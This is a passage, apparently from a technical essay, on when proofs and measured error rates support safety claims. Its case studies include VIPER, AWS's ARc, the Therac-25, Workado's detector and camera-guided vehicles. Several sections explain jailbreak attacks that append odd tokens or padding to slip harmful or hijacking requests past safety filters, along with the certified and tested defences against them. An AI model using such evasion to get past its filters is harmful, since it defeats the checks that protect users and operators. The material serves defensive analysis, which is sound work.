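| Squared product, (*m*₁*m*₂)² | 0.213 | 0.239 | 0.784 | 0.821 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.079 | 0.764 | 0.829 |
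| Repeated Bayesian updating | 0.328 | 0.140 | 0.760 | 0.917 |

The last two methods need data from both monitors running together, while the others let engineers develop the monitors separately. Squaring the product doesn't change its AUROC because the scores stay in the same order. Bayesian updating ranked the vehicle's moments best, but its probabilities were less accurate than those from the product or from logistic regression.

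The weighted average is a poor choice when a proof needs both assumptions to hold. If one monitor correctly gives 100 percent and the other correctly gives zero, equal weights produce 50 percent, even though the proof certainly does not apply.

For the product, Ruchkin and colleagues prove a limit on the average calibration error. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the monitors' maximum calibration errors and *V*₁ and *V*₂ the variances of their outputs, the limit is

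max[4*e*₁*e*₂, √(*V*₁*V*₂) + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₁*e*₂]

With both errors at 0.05 and both variances at 0.04, the limit is about 0.14. The corresponding limit for the weighted average is always at least 0.5, so it guarantees very little.

The proof also bounds overconfidence, which matters more for safety. Even for perfectly calibrated monitors, the bound allows the product of their scores to be up to 0.25 too high, so a combined score of 50 percent guarantees only a 25 percent chance that both assumptions hold. The safety proof shows that the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so the score can't overstate the chance of safety by more than it overstates the chance that the assumptions hold. This requires the safety proof's model to describe the real system whenever the assumptions hold.

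These bounds depend on the assumptions being independent given the combined score. If the assumptions share a cause of failure, they tend to fail together, so the probability that both hold is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. The product is too high when they tend to fail at different times. Ruchkin and colleagues reverse this, describing independence as cautious unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. With calibrated monitors, the union bound gives a safe lower limit of *m*₁ + *m*₂ − 1 in either case.

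Ruchkin and colleagues tried to make the scores more cautious by penalising overconfidence during calibration. For the underwater vehicle, their product was no longer overconfident in the test. For the car, the penalty barely helped, because one monitor became less reliable at scores of 90 percent or more, the range an operator is most likely to trust. They suggest using such scores as an early warning, not as the final decision on safety.

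### A detection rate that survives some attacks

A proof can also extend a measured rate to inputs that nobody tested. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a defence against attacks that add a string of odd-looking text to a harmful request so that a safety filter fails to recognise the request as harmful.

In the simplest version, the attacker can add up to *d* tokens (words or pieces of words) at the end. The method runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to *d*. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the attacker added no more than *d* tokens, one of those versions is the original request. Therefore, for a filter that always gives the same result for the same text,

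detection rate on altered prompts ≥ detection rate on the original prompts

With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the method was guaranteed to detect 92 percent of the harmful test prompts with up to 20 added tokens. Combining this measured rate with the proven inequality gives a claim that applies to harmful requests like the tested ones, whichever tokens an attacker adds within that limit.

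The method has to check a harmless prompt 21 times too, so false alarms could accumulate as they do over the steps of a task. It still accepted 94 percent of harmless prompts in the test, presumably because shortened versions of a prompt tend to get similar results.

The guarantee becomes impractical when the attacker can put tokens anywhere. Covering three scattered tokens in a prompt of 100 means checking about 167,000 versions. Kumar and colleagues offered faster variants that check only some versions, but those have no guarantee.

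The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the request. Later defences had to handle a much wider range of attacks and relied more on testing. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained filters on generated examples and had people spend an estimated 3,000 hours trying to defeat a prototype. In automated tests, a later version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. The tests covered a broad set of attacks, but there is no proof that the result holds for attacks outside that set.

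Even the original method's limit would be too tight for the airline. The 1,200 characters of padding that defeated one hijacking detector are about 300 tokens. Covering them would take 301 checks per message, and that would be enough only if the attacker put all the padding at the end.

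## How mixed claims have been presented and misrepresented

Erase-and-check's guarantee covers only a fixed number of added tokens, so the claim would become false if an advertiser left out that number. Sellers of microprocessors, medical machines and AI services have altered claims about proofs and error rates in similar ways. Some customers relied on the altered versions, and one company sued over a claim of proof.

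### VIPER, a microprocessor sold as proved correct

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed VIPER in the 1980s as a 32-bit microprocessor for systems such as aircraft and nuclear reactors. Charter Technologies, an English firm licensed to sell tools for it, advertised VIPER as the first microprocessor on the market with "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". NASA commissioned two verification specialists, Brock and Hunt, to review the work. Their *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991) found too little evidence for the claim of proof.

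RSRE had planned to describe the chip at four levels and prove that each level correctly implements the one above. The top level states what each instruction does. The next divides an instruction into phases, called major states. The third describes the chip's main components, or blocks, and the last describes its logic gates.

| Link | Work done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to major states | Machine-checked proof of more than a million steps | Complete |
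| Major states to blocks | None | No proof |
| Instructions directly to blocks | Machine-checked analysis of more than 7 million steps | Unfinished |
| Blocks to gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 test patterns | Not a proof |

Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge did the machine-checked work and completed the first link in *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (Cohn, 1987). This proof replaced one that an RSRE scientist had written by hand, which had missed errors in the description of the major states. One error was that the check for illegal instructions examined the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched.

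This proof about VIPER supports very little of the advertised claim, because no other proof connects the major states to the levels below. Cohn adds in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that both levels in the proof represent the arithmetic unit by the same expression, which never has to be evaluated, so the proof would succeed even if VIPER added numbers incorrectly.

In her second effort, Cohn worked out what the blocks do for each instruction but stopped before proving that the results match the top level. RSRE checked the gates with a method it called intelligent exhaustion, in which one test can cover many inputs. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 whenever one input is 0, so a single test covers both values of the other input. The method is as good as testing every input if the patterns cover every case, but RSRE never proved that its 6,000 patterns did. The team also simulated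 the 32-bit arithmetic unit as eight separate 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the whole unit.

Even a complete chain of proofs would have left out some of VIPER's safety features. For example, the chip stops if its memory takes too long to respond, but the top-level description doesn't mention this, so no proof against that description could cover it. Brock and Hunt concluded that engineers had extensively simulated and informally checked VIPER, but it "has not been formally verified".

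According to Hansard (1991), the minister Kenneth Carlisle defended the chip in Parliament, saying that nobody had found an error in the design and that its makers had documented and tested it more rigorously than any other microprocessor on the market. He attributed the dispute to "debate among theoreticians". John Kershaw, who led the project, wrote in a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report that he was confident in the design, but agreed that nobody can strictly claim a "proof" of a physical device. He also reported that a new automated method had confirmed the gate-level design of a later version in 1989, except for some comparators with too many inputs to analyse.

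Others defended the use of the word "proof". Martyn Thomas, head of the software company Praxis, argued that if only machine-checkable derivations count as proofs, "most of mathematics is unproven and unprovable" (quoted by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie in *Knowing Machines*). Mathematicians accept less formal arguments, but they would still ask whether the 6,000 patterns covered every case. According to Cohn, VIPER's designers understood verification to mean complete, formal proof in an explicit logic. The absence of known errors is good evidence that a chip is well tested, but that is a different claim from the one in the advertisement.

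The designers were often more careful in their own papers. In *The VIPER Microprocessor*, Kershaw (1987) warned that even after someone proves a program correct, the specifications of the program and the hardware "may still be wrong". In *VIPER project*, Kershaw (1990) described "a partial proof of correctness" that was still in progress.

These qualifications did not always reach the companies that needed them. According to a *Computer Weekly* article on the dispute, reposted in Windley (1990), *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, RSRE received a critical report from Cohn in May 1988, but Charter said it did not see her findings until mid-1989. Marconi, which manufactured the chips, had still not seen them in July 1990. By then Teknis, an Australian company that had spent 18 months building a railway-crossing system around VIPER, was threatening to sue both the Ministry and Charter for misrepresentation.

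Charter took the Ministry to court in January 1991. One of its complaints was that the Ministry had misrepresented VIPER as proved correct, although Charter had printed the same claim in its own advertising. The Ministry contested the case. MacKenzie recounts that Charter went into liquidation before the case could be heard, so no judge ruled on what counts as a mathematical proof.

### Amazon's "up to 99% accuracy"

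Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes ARc, its service that translates text into logic for a solver, in the language of proof. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "a verifiable proof" that a language model's response is accurate, from tools that "are not guessing or predicting accuracy". At the full launch, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the 99% figure and offered "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing".

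An accuracy of 99 percent has to come from testing, because a valid proof has no success rate. The mathematical guarantee covers only the solver, not the language models that write its formulas.

"Accuracy at detecting correct responses" most naturally means either the share of correct responses that the service recognises or the share of all its decisions that are right. When An and colleagues tested ARc's strictest setting, it recognised 14.9 percent of correct responses, and about 42 percent of all its decisions were right. Only its measured soundness, the share of decisions that were not false approvals, exceeded 99 percent.

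The advertised figure could still be correct. The announcements do not name a test, and An and colleagues' paper first appeared three months after the 2025 launch, so Amazon may have used other documents, other settings or another definition of accuracy. But a buyer can fairly object that the percentage has no stated denominator or test.

Amazon has a partial defence in its own descriptions of the service. The 2024 announcement refers to policies that experts have created, and AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) shows customers how to test and correct a policy and adjust the confidence threshold. An and colleagues' main test, by contrast, used uncorrected policies. A careful reader would also understand from "up to" that 99 percent is a best case. And withholding approval from a correct answer does limited harm if the system then rewrites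 the answer, as it does in one of AWS's examples.

Correcting the model helps too little to support this defence. Even with the corrected model of Ryanair's refund policy, ARc's decisions were right in only 38 of 62 cases (61 percent).

If two-thirds of the airline's 10,000 daily requests are valid, a manager who plans a workload around "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" would expect the system to approve about 6,600 of them automatically. But at ARc's measured recall, it would approve about 1,000.

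### The Therac-25's hundred-thousandfold improvement

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. In the original safety analysis, the analysts included events such as "computer selects wrong mode" but assigned them tiny probabilities with no basis in evidence about the software. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, they assumed the software had no design problems because much of it came from two earlier machines that had run for years without detectable errors.

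*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how a physicist in Chicago later found one of the Therac-25's software faults in the older Therac-20. On that machine the fault only blew fuses, because separate hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on. The Therac-20's safe record was therefore evidence about the software and those circuits together, which made it misleading when applied to the Therac-25, which relied largely on software alone.

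AECL made a much bolder numerical claim after a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose in July 1985. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they suspected a microswitch and redesigned that part of the machine. In September, the company wrote that its analysis of the changes indicated "an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude", which would make the machine at least 100,000 times safer.

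A repair to one part can achieve this only if that part caused almost all the danger. Let *m* be the rate of overdoses from the microswitch and *s* the rate from everything else, including software. If the repair divides *m* by 100,000, then

improvement = (*m* + *s*) / (*m*/100,000 + *s*)

Repairing the microswitch could make the machine 100,000 times safer only if the microswitch accounted for at least 99.999 percent of the original risk. If it had caused nine overdoses in ten, a perfect repair would have made the machine only ten times safer. AECL had not established that the microswitch caused the Hamilton accident at all. *The Therac-25 Incidents* points out that analyses like AECL's tend to assume independence and leave out things that are hard to quantify, in this case the software.

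The figure affected how a hospital in Yakima, Washington, interpreted an injury. A woman treated there after the modifications developed striped burns, and the staff asked AECL about them. AECL replied in February 1986 that the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25". The staff recorded the cause as unknown. A physicist at the hospital later wrote that, with such an improvement in safety, they had not believed the machine could have malfunctioned.

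A month after AECL's reply, a man in Tyler, Texas, received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. A second patient there received an overdose three weeks later, and both men died. The hospital's physicist and the machine's operator then found the trigger. If the operator corrected a typing mistake quickly enough, the software missed the change and the machine's settings no longer matched one another, a fault that no improvement to a microswitch could have prevented.

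The Tyler hospital had treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first accident. By the rule of three, 500 patients without an overdose support an upper limit of about 0.6 percent, or one in 170, on the risk of an overdose per patient. That record could not have supported a claim of extreme safety, even if every patient had been an independent trial.

AECL's engineers did investigate, and the fault was hard to reproduce without practice. But the company told the hospital in Yakima that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although Leveson and Turner note that it must at least have known about the Hamilton injury.

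In a later, more cautious analysis, AECL used the Therac-25's history to assign every software event a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 hours, and assumed that software would not limit the effects of a software fault. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* calls that assumption reasonable and conservative, but compares using a single rate to giving every possible failure of a car the same probability.

AECL acknowledged in its report that the results depended on the rate chosen, and it hired a consultant to inspect the code. The inspection could not provide high confidence in the functions that scan the beam and select its energy, so AECL added hardware interlocks for both. That was a much better response than choosing a smaller probability, because the interlocks can prevent harm even if the software fails more often than estimated.

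### Workado's 98 percent

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of making a false, misleading or unsubstantiated accuracy claim. Workado had advertised 98 percent accuracy (98.3 percent in the FTC's complaint). It also said it had trained the detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

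According to the complaint in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), outside developers trained Workado's detector on abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado relied on those developers' published test results and never checked whether the detector worked as well on the marketing text its customers typically submitted. The FTC puts the detector's accuracy on nonacademic AI-generated text at about 53 percent.

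An FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". If 53 percent is the share of AI-written texts that the detector recognised, as the FTC's analysis suggests, that comparison also depends on how often the detector flagged human writing. On an equal mix of AI and human texts, a detector that catches 53 percent of the AI texts is right 76 percent of the time if it flags 1 percent of the human texts, but is no better than chance if it flags 53 percent of them. The FTC's announcement calls 53 percent "the accuracy rate on general-purpose content", which makes a figure for AI-written text look like a figure for all text.

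The FTC's case rests on the rule that a company needs competent and reliable evidence for a claim when it makes the claim, so it doesn't depend on the coin toss. Tests on scholarly abstracts are poor evidence about blog posts. Workado could have argued that it had passed on the developers' published results in good faith, but the case settled, so no trial tested that argument or the FTC's evidence.

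The FTC approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of any AI-content detector without adequate evidence, and it must keep that evidence, notify eligible customers and submit compliance reports. The proposed version was to last 20 years and required the company to describe its evidence on any web page about a product covered by such a claim. Describing the evidence is a useful rule for any advertised percentage because it makes a mismatch between the test and the product much easier to notice.

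### "End-to-end safety guarantees" for vehicles

News coverage can overstate a guarantee even when the researchers explain its limits. A *Quanta Magazine* article, reprinted by Nautilus, describes work by Sayan Mitra and colleagues on cars and aircraft that steer by camera. It states that testing alone cannot provide guarantees but Mitra's team can. It also states that the team has proved the safety of lane tracking and landing systems. In the article, Corina Pasareanu, who worked on the TaxiNet analyses, praises the team's "end-to-end safety guarantees".

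The article explains the condition further down. The team first shows that the vehicle is safe if its perception is perfect. It then calculates how wrong perception can be before safety fails, and calls this limit a perception contract. The article compares it to a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver who keeps the reading 5 miles per hour below the speed limit will never speed.

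The proof therefore shows that the vehicle is safe if perception errors stay within the limit. Mitra separately offers "a statistical guarantee" that a neural network's errors do stay within it. Suppose tests showed that errors were within the limit in 99.9 percent of camera frames. At ten frames a second, about six frames in a ten-minute drive would exceed it. The vehicle might well recover from each one, but the proof would not guarantee that. The 99.9 percent would also apply only to weather and lighting like those in the tests.

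"End-to-end" is technically accurate here, because the analysis follows an error from the camera through the controller to the vehicle's movement instead of examining the network alone. But a general reader could easily think the phrase means that the guarantee covers everything that might go wrong. The Boeing engineer in the article is more cautious, saying that simulations show better alignment with the runway and that a major challenge is determining the uncertainty in the team's own estimates.

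### The airline's claim, overstated and defensible

The hypothetical airline could make all of these mistakes in one sentence:

> Our formally verified refund agent is up to 99.4 percent accurate, with provable assurance that every refund follows our policy.

Each phrase has some basis in the airline's evidence:

| Phrase | How it overstates the evidence | A similar case | What the evidence supports |
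|---|---|---|---|
| "Formally verified refund agent" | Describes the whole system in terms that fit only its strongest part | VIPER | The proof covers the policy engine |
| "99.4 percent accurate" | Uses a figure with a different denominator from the one readers will assume | The FTC's 53 percent | 0.6 percent of all requests end in a false approval by the translator |
| "Up to" | Presents the best case as typical | Workado's 98 percent | A measured rate for ordinary traffic, with an upper limit |
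| "Every refund follows our policy" | Drops the assumptions | Vehicle guarantees | The engine follows its rules if the statements it receives are true |

To replace that sentence, the airline needs a limit it can defend. If its translator has ARc's test record, the cautious 95 percent upper limit on false approvals is 1.6 percent of requests. The airline could then add a limit for attacks the detector misses, but it would have to assume that future attacks resemble the tested ones, and the total would leave out the clerk's mistakes.

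A simpler method is to count every hostile request as a success for the attacker, which assumes that the detector and the clerk stop none of them. If at most 1 percent of requests are hostile, the total is 1.6 + 1, or 2.6 percent. Using the detector's measured miss rate would lower the total only to about 2.3 percent, because each part would then need a stricter limit to keep the overall confidence at 95 percent.

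The airline could then write:

> With 95 percent confidence, a translation error or a hidden instruction leads to a payment that our policy forbids in no more than 2.6 percent of refund requests. This limit applies to traffic like our test set, in which about a third of requests had no valid basis, and assumes that at most 1 percent of requests are hostile. A machine-checked proof shows that our policy engine applies its written rules correctly to the statements it receives. We estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the proof does not fit the engine or the policy now in use, in which case the limit may not hold. The limit does not cover payments to customers who lie about their flights.

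At 10,000 requests a day, 2.6 percent is 260 forbidden payments, compared with the 96 estimated from the airline's measured rates. The airline could lower the limit by testing its translator on more requests.

An advertisement needs a shorter claim, which can still be accurate. The airline could say that a proved rule engine checks every refund, and that in tests the translator wrongly approved 6 requests in 1,000 and the attack detector missed 36 percent of attacks.
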